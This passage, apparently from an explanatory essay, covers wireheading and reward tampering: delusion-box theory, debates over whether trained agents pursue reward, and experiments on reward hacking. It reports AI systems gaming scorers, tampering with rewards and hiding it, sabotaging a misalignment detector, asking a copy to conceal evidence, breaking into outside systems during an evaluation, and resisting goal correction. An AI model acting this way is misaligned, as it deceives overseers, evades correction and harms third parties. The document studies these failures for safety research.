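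Ring and Orseau compare four ideal planners modeled on AIXI. The *reinforcement-learning agent* maximizes the reward that arrives with its observations, so it programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It does this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that an environment without a box would always pay the full reward. Using the box is therefore better at the latest when

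P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is 67 percent sure the box exists. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is 91 percent. Doing well at the real task therefore delays the agent's use of the box but does not prevent it, because exploration can make the agent almost certain the box exists.

The *goal-seeking agent* gains utility once, when it reaches its goal, and the value halves with every step of delay. Ring and Orseau define the goal as a function of the agent's observations, so the right series of false observations fully satisfies it. The agent can program the box to produce the shortest series that counts as success. If this takes 3 steps and reaching the goal without the box takes 10, using the box is better once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1 percent. The *prediction-seeking agent* gains utility by correctly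 predicting its next observation, and it uses the box to make its observations predictable.

Only the *knowledge-seeking agent* avoids constant use of the box. It gains utility by ruling out possible environments, and the output of its own program gives it no new information about the environment outside the box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) limits this result to cases where the agent cannot predict the environment and the box cannot produce all observations at random with equal probability. Otherwise, random noise from the box could be as surprising as anything outside it.

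Aslanides showed a similar weakness by putting a source of random noise next to the agents' starting point. Two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise indefinitely. A third, which sought observations that changed its beliefs about the environment, explored normally. But even this agent would have no particular reason to put apricots on plates, so knowledge-seeking does not give designers a general way to specify a task.

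Ring and Orseau present their results as statements with supporting arguments. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the arguments for the three agents that use the delusion box are not complete proofs. He still takes the problem seriously and proposes basing utility on the agent's model of its environment instead of on its observations.

A real agent could delude itself through ordinary actions, without a special device. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes an inner reward ř from the observed reward r = d_s(ř), where the function d_s describes any distortion between them. The distortion depends on the state of the world, s, so any action that changes the state may also change the distortion. For example, an agent playing chess moves a limb to change the position on the board, but the same movement could affect its sensors.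 If the agent sets its reward sensor to report 1 permanently, d_s returns 1 for every inner reward.

An agent may still have reasons to act on the world after it takes control of its reward. Ring and Orseau consider a second setting, in which the environment can also rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent can receive the maximum reward at every step as long as its program stays intact. It then has the same best policy as an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. Because it needs to alter only its reward, it can still detect threats to its program.

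The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which leaves them blind to danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might therefore look for a safe state before using the delusion box, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The agent in Aslanides' maze became useless after it changed its sensors, but nothing in the maze threatened its reward. If something did, an agent in control of its sensors could remain active and come into conflict with people who wanted to restore the sensors.

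### Which cases count as wireheading

The word *wireheading* comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes implanted in the pleasure centers of their brains kept stimulating themselves and neglected to eat. Writers on AI apply the word to different kinds of behavior. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong tries to find what the clear cases have in common, using the example of an AI that controls the weather and is rewarded for increasing air pressure.

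| What the AI does | Does the pressure of the atmosphere rise? | Armstrong's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its internal reward counter | No | Wireheading |
| Alters the wire that feeds the counter | No | Wireheading |
| Threatens the people who decide what signal to send | No | Wireheading |
| Seizes the world's barometers and sets them to record high pressure | No | Wireheading |
| Builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air | Only inside the domes | Wireheading |
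| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | Yes | A failure of alignment, but not a central case of wireheading |

Armstrong concludes that an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal G, it "manipulates some narrow measurement channel that is intended to measure G", and the channel no longer measures G afterwards. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures, as a barometer is much smaller than the atmosphere. Releasing carbon dioxide to increase air pressure isn't wireheading, because it changes the atmosphere itself rather than a narrow channel. It still fails because the designers wanted higher pressure for the sake of better weather for people, and "increase air pressure" doesn't fully describe that goal.

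In the dome case, every barometer correctly measures the pressure around it, but the readings are misleading because they no longer respond to the weather outside. Everitt and colleagues' test for input tampering therefore gives the same answer as Armstrong's definition. A storm would not affect the barometers in their domes, but would still affect barometers in an atmosphere full of carbon dioxide.

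The definition has no sharp boundary, however. Armstrong imagines the domes growing and merging until a single dome covers the planet. Pumping air into this dome would raise the pressure of the whole atmosphere and would no longer count as wireheading, so there must be ambiguous cases between the small domes and the large one. A reader objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an optimal agent to build medium-sized domes, because a small change in the goal can cause a sudden change in the best plan. If so, ambiguous cases may be rare in practice, but they are still possible in principle.

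A channel's narrowness also depends on how much its measurement is meant to represent. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent increased its score by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the course. Armstrong does not think this is wireheading, because hitting targets was already a large part of what the agent was supposed to do. If the score were meant to reflect the development of a whole city, as in the game SimCity, earning it by going in circles would be much closer to wireheading. He makes a similar point about schools that teach to the test, which aim at test results but usually by drilling skills and facts, as a teacher might do anyway.

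Whether an AI is wireheading also depends on what its designers want. In Stuart Armstrong's *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019), an AI receives a reward if a human presses a button to show that it is behaving well. The AI tricks the human into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading. Armstrong then supposes that the human is a meddlesome government inspector and that the designers want her to press the button and leave. The same software then behaves the same way but achieves what its designers wanted, so it is not wireheading.

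Everitt and colleagues' account also depends on intention, because it defines tampering by the conditions that the designers intended to hold. An auditor therefore cannot identify wireheading from the agent's code and behavior without knowing what the reading was supposed to measure. But a planner scored on the camera image has the same incentive whatever its designers intended, because the picture is worth 8.9 to it and the apricot 6.

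Tom Everitt suggested different terms in a reply to Armstrong's definition of wireheading. He uses *reward hacking* for any case where the observed reward differs from the true reward or performance on the task. He divides it into *reward gaming*, as with the fake apricots, and *reward tampering*, which modifies the process that computes rewards. He further divides tampering by whether it targets the reward function, the observations or the preferences of a user who gives feedback. He restates Armstrong's definition as tampering with the measurement of the goal.

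These terms help describe what the agent has changed, but some cases are still hard to classify. Everitt and colleagues' later paper excludes gaming from reward tampering in one place, but elsewhere describes input tampering as a kind of gaming in which altered inputs fool an unchanged reward function. Whether such a case counts as gaming depends on whether the measuring process includes only the scoring program or also the camera and everything in front of it. A plastic apricot on the plate is ordinary gaming, while a picture taped to the lens is tampering. A picture standing between the plate and the camera could be either until the designers specify which parts of the scene count as the sensor.

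*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that wireheading and other reward hacking need fundamentally different solutions, because preventing wireheading requires systems that do not control their reward signals and cannot come to control them. The apricot machine supports this view. A scoring program that recognizes plastic fruit would match the reward more closely to the real goal and stop the machine from earning points with a fake apricot, but it would not help if the machine could replace the camera's signal with a recording of a real one.

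## What systems trained on readings come to pursue

The apricot planner holds up the picture because the camera image is its objective. Nobody writes such an objective into a language model, so a trained model may pursue the score, the task or something else. If it pursues the score, the theory of sensor tampering applies to it directly. If it has only picked up habits that scored well in training, it may never tamper with its sensors, though some of those habits may be bad.

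### The case that agents will pursue the reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyzes an idealized agent that must learn its goal from what it observes. Its designers send a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what that was. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them. Cohen and colleagues find that the agent can never distinguish the reward, which they call the message, from the state of the world it stands for, which they call the referent.

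The apricot machine's reward could depend on real apricots or on the camera image. Delivering real apricots would earn a reward under both hypotheses. If the machine showed the camera a picture of apricots instead and was rewarded, that would rule out the first hypothesis. The machine therefore has a reason to try the picture once.

The earlier figures show when the experiment pays. A fetched apricot is worth 6 points per round. The picture is worth 8.9 if reward follows the image and −1 if it requires a real apricot. Suppose that the machine gives the camera hypothesis a probability p, has n rounds left, and learns the truth from a single try. If the camera hypothesis is true, the machine gains 2.9 points in each of the n rounds. If it is false, the machine loses 7 points once. Trying the picture is worthwhile when

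p · 2.9n > (1 − p) · 7.

A machine that gives the camera hypothesis a 1 percent chance should try the picture if it has at least 239 rounds left. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, it needs about 24,000 rounds. A machine that cares only about the current round must give the hypothesis more than a 71 percent chance, which is why such myopia is among the remedies Cohen and colleagues discuss.

The argument rests on six assumptions. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay written for a prize, Cohen estimates how likely each assumption is to fail among the most advanced agents if their builders don't try to make it fail. He deliberately errs toward optimism, so his real estimates of failure may be lower.

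| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Cohen's optimistic estimate that it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly | 40% that it fails for at least 40% of agents |
| 3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the intended goal and against the goal of receiving the signal | 25% that it fails for at least 35% of agents |
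| 4. Experiments that tell the two goals apart cost it little | 30% that it fails for at least 30% of agents |
| 5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some way to intervene in the reward probably exists | 15% that it fails for at least 10% of agents |
| 6. It can probably beat a weaker opponent at any game that can be won | 5% that it fails for at least 1% of agents |

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead the agent to try the picture. Assumptions 5 and 6 concern whether it could then keep control of its reward while people tried to stop it. Cohen gives only a 10 percent chance that every such agent will violate at least one of the six. He concludes that an agent that satisfies all six and plans over the long term would kill everyone, and he puts the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 39 percent or more. These numbers are one person's judgments, mostly about laws, governments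 and the behavior of companies, so they provide little evidence about what any existing system pursues.

The third assumption bears most directly on trained systems. In the worked example, a machine that gave the camera hypothesis a prior of one in 10,000 would deliver real apricots for a very long time, and one that gave it a prior of zero would never stop. A training process that reliably produced a strong bias towards apricots would therefore defeat the argument, even though the data never ruled out the camera hypothesis.

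### The case that reward only shapes the agent

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner denies that reinforcement learning will typically produce "reward optimizers". He defines these as agents that reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. For example, if training rewards an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza when it could have only one.

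His argument starts from what the training algorithm does with a reward. In the simplest method, called REINFORCE, each attempt changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = η · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a | o),

where r is the reward, b is a running average of past rewards, and η is a small constant. The last term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action a more likely after the observation o. If the average is 0.8, an action that earns a reward of 1 becomes slightly more likely, and an action that earns 0 becomes less likely by a step four times as large. The reward only sets the size and sign of the step. The network doesn't need to contain any representation of the reward for this to work, and it certainly doesn't need to want it.

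On this account, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. If the apricot machine earned its rewards by recognizing apricots and reaching for them, training strengthened recognizing and reaching. Training doesn't directly reinforce actions the machine never tried, so a machine that never held up a picture in training would have no trained tendency to do so, no matter how well the picture would have scored.

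Turner added a note in 2023 that limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE. The essay therefore doesn't cover AIXI or other planners with an explicit reward objective. Its argument may not always hold even for policy-gradient methods, because a network trained this way could become a mesa-optimizer with reward as its objective.

Language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning, reward and misbehaving AI systems before their reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have thoughts about earning reward, which training can strengthen like any others. This weakens Turner's argument that an agent could not make reward its main goal early in training because it would not yet know that reward existed. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still expects that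 standard training will not produce it spontaneously.

### Where the accounts disagree

Cohen uses an example about video games to answer the objection that trained agents will not be trying to maximize reward. An agent faces one unfamiliar game after another and plays each 50 times. To play well, it has to guess what produces the reward, test the guess, and act on what it has learned. Cohen concludes that an agent that does well at such tasks must be capable of optimizing reward on purpose. His opponents replied that people manage new games by starting with expectations about what counts as success and revising them. Cohen thinks this is the same strategy, since players learn from the score whether they have succeeded.

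The opponents also cited humans, who mostly do not live for the signals their brains learn from. Cohen considers this weak evidence. Humans have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that did not come from reinforcement learning, and he suspects that evolution also gave them instincts to avoid easy ways of triggering the brain's reward system. An artificial agent would have no such protection unless someone built it in.

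The video-game example shows that a general agent must be able to treat a score as evidence of success, but not what the agent will do once the score visibly stops indicating success, for example when it finds a bug that adds points without any play. Cohen expects an agent that has found reward-seeking useful in one setting to consider it in others and discover that it works there too. On Turner's account, the agent may use this strategy only in settings like those where training reinforced it.

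Both accounts predict that a model will repeat an exploit that earned it reward during training, so such examples don't show which account is right. They differ on what an agent will do when it learns of a new way to get reward that training never reinforced. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to try it and keep using it if it yields reward. Turner expects the agent to keep doing the kinds of things that earned reward before.

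### Models that grade their own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports an experiment that gives a model direct control over its reward. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarized news articles in one sentence. The researchers trained them with REINFORCE for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the control condition, an external check of the answer set the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model also graded its answer from 0 to 1, and this grade was the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model graded itself the same way, but the external check still set the reward.

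On summaries, Llama's reward under self-grading rose to about 0.95 while its measured quality stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and quality were both about 0.20. The average grade exceeded the average quality by about 0.92 under self-grading and by about 0.55 in the honest condition, where inflating the grade earned nothing. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the model's control over its reward accounted for the other 0.37 or so. On film reviews, self-grading inflated the grade by only about 0.20, and the honest condition produced almost no inflation on reviews or arithmetic.

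A high grade was an output that earned reward, so both accounts predict that training would make it more common. Under self-grading, a good summary earned no more reward than a bad one with the same grade, so the reward didn't push the models to write better. This means the poor summaries also don't show that the models had stopped pursuing good ones. Mistral kept an accuracy of about 0.75 on arithmetic even while inflating its grades.

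The measure of summary quality was also an indicator, because it counted the words a summary shared with a reference text. The study covered only two small models and a very simple form of tampering. Its clearest practical result came from the honest condition, where taking the grade out of the reward removed much of the inflation. The researchers warn that this may not work on models that understand how their self-assessments influence later decisions, such as whether a developer releases them.

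### Gridworlds with a hidden score

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) rebuilds the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from 2017, as text that a language model can read. Each world has an observed reward, which stands for M(o), and a hidden reward for what the designers want, which stands for G(s). In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps, but it gets reward whenever it crosses an arrow tile in the right direction, so it can step back and forth over one tile, which is gaming. In Tomato Watering, the agent is supposed to water plants, but it can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered, which is tampering.

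Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models without any training on the worlds, over 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

| Model | Boat Race, observed | Boat Race, hidden | Tomato Watering, observed | Tomato Watering, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
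| Approximate maximum | 50 | 45 | 55 | 15 |

In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini got stuck in the loop of stepping on and off a single arrow. It continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but the model that completed laps earned far more of both rewards, so GPT-5-mini did not do well even on the measure it was supposedly exploiting.

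The tomato results come closer to tampering, because three of the four models earned much more observed reward than hidden reward. But even GPT-5-mini earned only about a quarter of the reward available to an agent that fully used the bucket. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap between observed and hidden reward as consistent with exploiting the observation channel, but a model that occasionally visited the bucket without understanding it could also have produced a gap.

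The prompts make motives even harder to infer. They described the grid and the available actions but not the goal or the rewards, so that the models could not simply recall the known tests. A model that hasn't been told the goal cannot knowingly choose reward over it. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, although the Thinking version scored even higher without the instruction.

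In another world, a short route incurs a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent to avoid it at all times. All four models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. This is unsafe, but it also fails to maximize reward, because an agent that had worked out the rewards would have taken the longer route under supervision. Good behavior was not a reliable guide to motive either. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored almost perfectly in a test of whether agents accept being shut down, but it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

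Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four of the worlds. The training method samples several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score better than the rest. Before training, the models did badly on both rewards and showed no such gap. Afterwards, the 7-billion and 14-billion models had settled into the loop in Boat Race, earning about 22 points of observed reward while their hidden reward ended near zero.

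Three attempted remedies did not change the models' strategies: giving separate credit to each step, letting the model see ten past steps instead of two, and rewarding more varied output. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the result in the supervisor world. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models were competent enough to find a nearby source of reward at once, and so never tried the behavior that would have served them better. Training therefore had no example of a full lap to reinforce.

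This is close to Turner's account, because the reward reinforced what the models had done and they ended up with less than half of the available observed reward. It doesn't refute Cohen and colleagues, whose first assumption is that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a human. It also tests only gaming, because Tomato Watering was not one of the training worlds.

### Whether a model acts on what it thinks its grader rewards

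A system can exploit a flawed reward without considering rewards at all. A coding model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" may do so out of habit, while another model may work out what the grader will accept and write that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second behavior *reward-seeking* and points out that exploiting a flawed reward and reward-seeking do not imply each other. A reward-seeker may behave well if it believes that the grader rewards good behavior.

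In their example, a user asked a late training checkpoint of a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Written reasoning like this is informative, but a model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety research organization Apollo Research, therefore looked for a way to measure the effect of the beliefs themselves.

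They take two copies of a model and train each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy reads that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing repeated operations in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy reads the reverse. They then give both copies coding tasks and compare how often each uses comprehensions:

grader gap = rate in the copy whose grader rewards them − rate in the copy whose grader penalizes them.

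If the rates were 80 and 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points. A model that followed the leadership instead would have a negative gap. It matters that the two authorities disagree, because a model that reads only about a grader's preference for comprehensions might start using them for innocent reasons, such as inferring that users like them too or having seen the word more often.

Højmark and colleagues ran the test on several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in favor of the grader tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. The gap stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as the user and the leadership, so training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

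The same dependence appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early checkpoint's honesty but a large effect on the late checkpoint's. If a developer saw the late checkpoint keep its promises, it might be doing so only because it believed someone was grading promises.

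Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose dispositions they knew. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit rewards, and its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less strongly. The researchers also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or the leadership, and on short Python tasks the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to flatter.

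These results count against a strong reading of Turner's claim, that reinforcement learning leaves a model indifferent to reward. Under ordinary capability training, o3 came to act on what it believed a grader rewarded, even against its developer's stated wishes. But in the coding tests, o3 chose between two harmless styles. Turner has since proposed a stricter standard for a reward optimizer, which includes trying to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 experiments did not test for this, because none of them gave the model a way to seize the reward channel.

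These results also don't show that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition includes both a model that values a grader's approval as an end and one that uses approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Both would respond to the documents in the same way, but they could behave very differently after deployment, when a grader's approval no longer protects anything. The checkpoints also predate safety training, so the gap could be a different size in a released model.

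Evidence from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supports a similar conclusion but is weaker. Højmark and colleagues cite its report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. They also cite a report that the later model Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behavior. A model can be aware of a grader without obeying it, and Højmark and colleagues do not count these findings as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

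### From gaming to tampering

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), sorts known exploits by what the model takes advantage of. A model can exaggerate surface features that raters like, such as length or flattery. It can skip the real work and invent plausible reasoning for a guessed answer. It can exploit a judge's known biases. The fourth kind of exploit is tampering, in which the model alters the tests, logs and observation channels through which people see its work. Wang and colleagues expect models to move from surface features towards tampering as they become more capable.

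Anthropic ran an early experiment to find out, in a controlled setting, how specification gaming could develop into more concerning behavior (Denison et al., 2024). The researchers led a model through tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) reports that the model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and tried to hide it in seven of those 45. The experiment showed that a language model could generalize from gaming to tampering, but that it rarely did, even in a setting built to bring the behavior out. Current models are far more advanced than those of 2024, so the rate is weak evidence of how often they would tamper.

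Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production training found that a model that learned to exploit the rewards on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misaligned behavior, which The Decoder says was probably an attempt to avoid detection. Ozer and colleagues put the rate of attempted sabotage in this evaluation at 12 percent. The figure comes from one safety-research task, so it doesn't estimate how often such a model would sabotage ordinary work.

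Sabotaging a safety tool did not increase the model's reward on its coding tasks. If the model had only learned to maximize a score, it would have had no obvious reason to do this, unless it expected detection to put its later rewards at risk. The finding fits better with the idea that reward strengthens whatever disposition produced the rewarded act, and that this disposition can be broader than the act.

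An experiment with the training prompts supports this interpretation. According to The Decoder, strict prompts against hacking made models more likely to sabotage and lie. Anthropic also tried "inoculation prompts", which tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in this setting, to keep the hacking from spreading into wider misbehavior. The model can earn the same reward for the same exploit under either prompt. If it still learns different things, what it comes to pursue depends on the meaning of the act in its context as well as on the reward.

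Anthropic also tried to repair the model with human feedback, but this only partly worked. The model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when it wrote code. This could have happened because the feedback reinforced good behavior only in the situations it covered, or because the model learned where people were judging it, and the result does not show which.

### Cheating by recent agents

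Coding tests can measure gaming directly if honest success is impossible. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, gives models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by favoring the tests over the instructions, so the pass rate measures cheating, although a model might also pass because it interpreted the tests as the better statement of what the user wants.

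Most evaluations can be passed either honestly or by cheating, which makes their results hard to interpret. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. It counts a model as cheating if the model gains from exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model sometimes uncovered information about hidden tests or expected answers.

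| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24. Counting cheating as failure can understate what the model could do, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data from several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems.

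The examples METR describes are closer to gaming than to tampering, since a model that learns the expected answer does not change how the test works. The high rate does not necessarily reflect a fixed preference of the model. METR notes that the prompts in its software and the wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat.

METR was somewhat reassured by how open the misbehavior was. OpenAI had avoided training the model against its written reasoning, and the company's monitoring had caught relevant incidents, which it shared. METR inferred that OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehavior, because training might have taught that model to hide it. There were already some grounds for this concern, since in some incidents GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. OpenAI's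 communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

In the most serious known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated over a total of six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had been communicating, and that some 700 took part in the attack.

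According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the company noze's account of the report, the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt's own summary (2026) describes a days-long effort to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. The agents had therefore treated the scoring process as something to investigate and influence, separately from the security problems they were supposed to solve.

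Cohen and colleagues' argument implies that capable agents would behave this way, and the behavior here was on a far larger scale than in the small gridworld models. It is also much harder to describe as a single learned trick than a model's habit of skipping tests. Still, training may have strengthened a general tendency to pass by any available means, which Turner's account allows for. An agent with this tendency would study the scorer because it took passing to be its task. An agent that wanted the score itself would also study the scorer throughout the evaluation. The two would behave differently only when offered a higher score for work they knew had failed.

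## Defining the goal over the state of the world

An agent that ranks plans by what its scorer will report has a reason to influence the scorer. Designers can remove this reason by making the agent rank plans by what it predicts will happen in the world. The agent then uses the scorer's reports only as evidence about the world, but the designers still have to specify which state of the world it should aim for.

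### Judging predictions by the present goal

An agent of this kind is an outcome-based planner. Its *utility function* gives each state a number for how good it is, and the agent applies its present utility function to the states its world model predicts.

Suppose the apricot machine considers holding up the picture. Its model predicts a picture in front of the lens, a camera image of an apricot, and an empty plate. The utility function depends only on the plate, so this plan scores nothing and would waste the machine's effort. Rewriting the utility function to count empty plates as successes doesn't help either, because the machine evaluates that plan with its current function.

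*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this difference with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers people the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. An agent that maximizes reward would enter the machine, but an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not.

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) described *observation-utility* agents, whose utility function takes the whole history of their actions and observations. Because the history includes actions, the function can assign no value to an image of an apricot if the agent has just held up a picture of one. As *Stable Pointers to Value II* explains, such an agent judges plans with its current utility function and doesn't try to predict that function's later output. It therefore gains nothing by changing that output.

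This form of goal is so general that it guarantees little by itself. Any agent fits it, because one can always write a function that gives 1 to histories in which the agent acts as it would have anyway, and 0 to all others. Everitt and colleagues show the strength and weakness of history-based goals with a small grid, in which the agent is supposed to bring a diamond to a goal area but can add fake diamonds to its own view. A function that rewards the agent only for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping would prevent this, but a designer who knew those steps could program them directly.

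### Computing utility from a learned model

Hibbard proposed a more practical form in 2012. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges their happiness by this belief, so he has a reason to avoid delusions about them.

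Let h be the history of actions and observations, q the most probable model given that history, and z a possible history of the model's internal states. The utility of h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

summed over all z. If the machine is 95 percent sure that a real apricot is on the plate, and an apricot is worth 1, the utility is 0.95. Holding up a picture doesn't increase it, because the history includes that action and the model can explain the image without an apricot.

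In one of Hibbard's two examples, a variable in the environment is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. It can observe the variable or overwrite its own observation with any value. If it always observes, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. The agent therefore keeps observing, because always overwriting the observation would force it to guess every time and average 0.5.

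The agent in this example cannot change the variable, so the result shows only why it would want accurate information. Even then, Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing more from observing. He presents his examples as demonstrations and does not prove that all agents of this type avoid deluding themselves.

He does prove that such an agent will not rewrite its utility function, because it judges each possible rewrite by the function it already has. The proof assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, and that it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement.

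The harder problem is that designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. In chess, they can program the whole model in advance, so they can state the goal in its terms. In the physical world, they know only some of what the model will contain. Hibbard suggests they supply specifications, such as descriptions or images, for the agent to match with structures in its model. His example is a function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to find John Smith and his health in its model. A specification may match nothing or several things. Hibbard assumes that matching algorithms exist but does not describe how they would work.

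A designer with no prior knowledge of the environment can't define a model-based goal. Hibbard argues that goals defined on observations have the same difficulty, because such a designer can't tell which observations are good. Even relying on a reward signal assumes that the signal correctly indicates what the agent should do.

### What happens when the goal changes

People who build an agent may later want to correct its goal by changing the settings of its reward function. A standard reinforcement learning agent maximizes Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state at time t and Θ_t is the settings at that time, so it can gain by changing the settings itself. Under *current-reward-function optimization*, an agent planning at time k instead maximizes Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), which judges all later states by the settings at time k. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on agents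 that can rewrite any part of their own code.

The agent will choose its later actions by whatever settings it has then. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its present settings, while one that plans as though it would follow them forever has no reason to protect or change them.

Everitt and colleagues compare these designs in the grid where the initial settings reward rocks instead of diamonds and a visit to the user corrects this mistake. They also consider two agents that try to learn the intended reward function.

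| Agent | Reward function it uses to judge plans | Behavior in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The one in force when each reward arrives | Avoids the user, changes the diamond setting, and delivers rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, taking later changes into account | The present one | Avoids the user and delivers rocks |
| Current function, ignoring later changes | The present one | Does not avoid the user, and delivers diamonds after the correction |
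| Direct learning | The intended one, which it infers from the user's information | Visits the user as soon as possible, then delivers diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The one it would have if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and delivers diamonds |

An agent with no incentive to change its goal can still have an incentive to protect a wrong one, as the second agent does. The third agent accepts the correction but has no reason to seek it. It succeeds here because the user is on its direct route. Designers might still prefer the second agent if they worry more about accidental damage to the reward function than about being unable to correct it.

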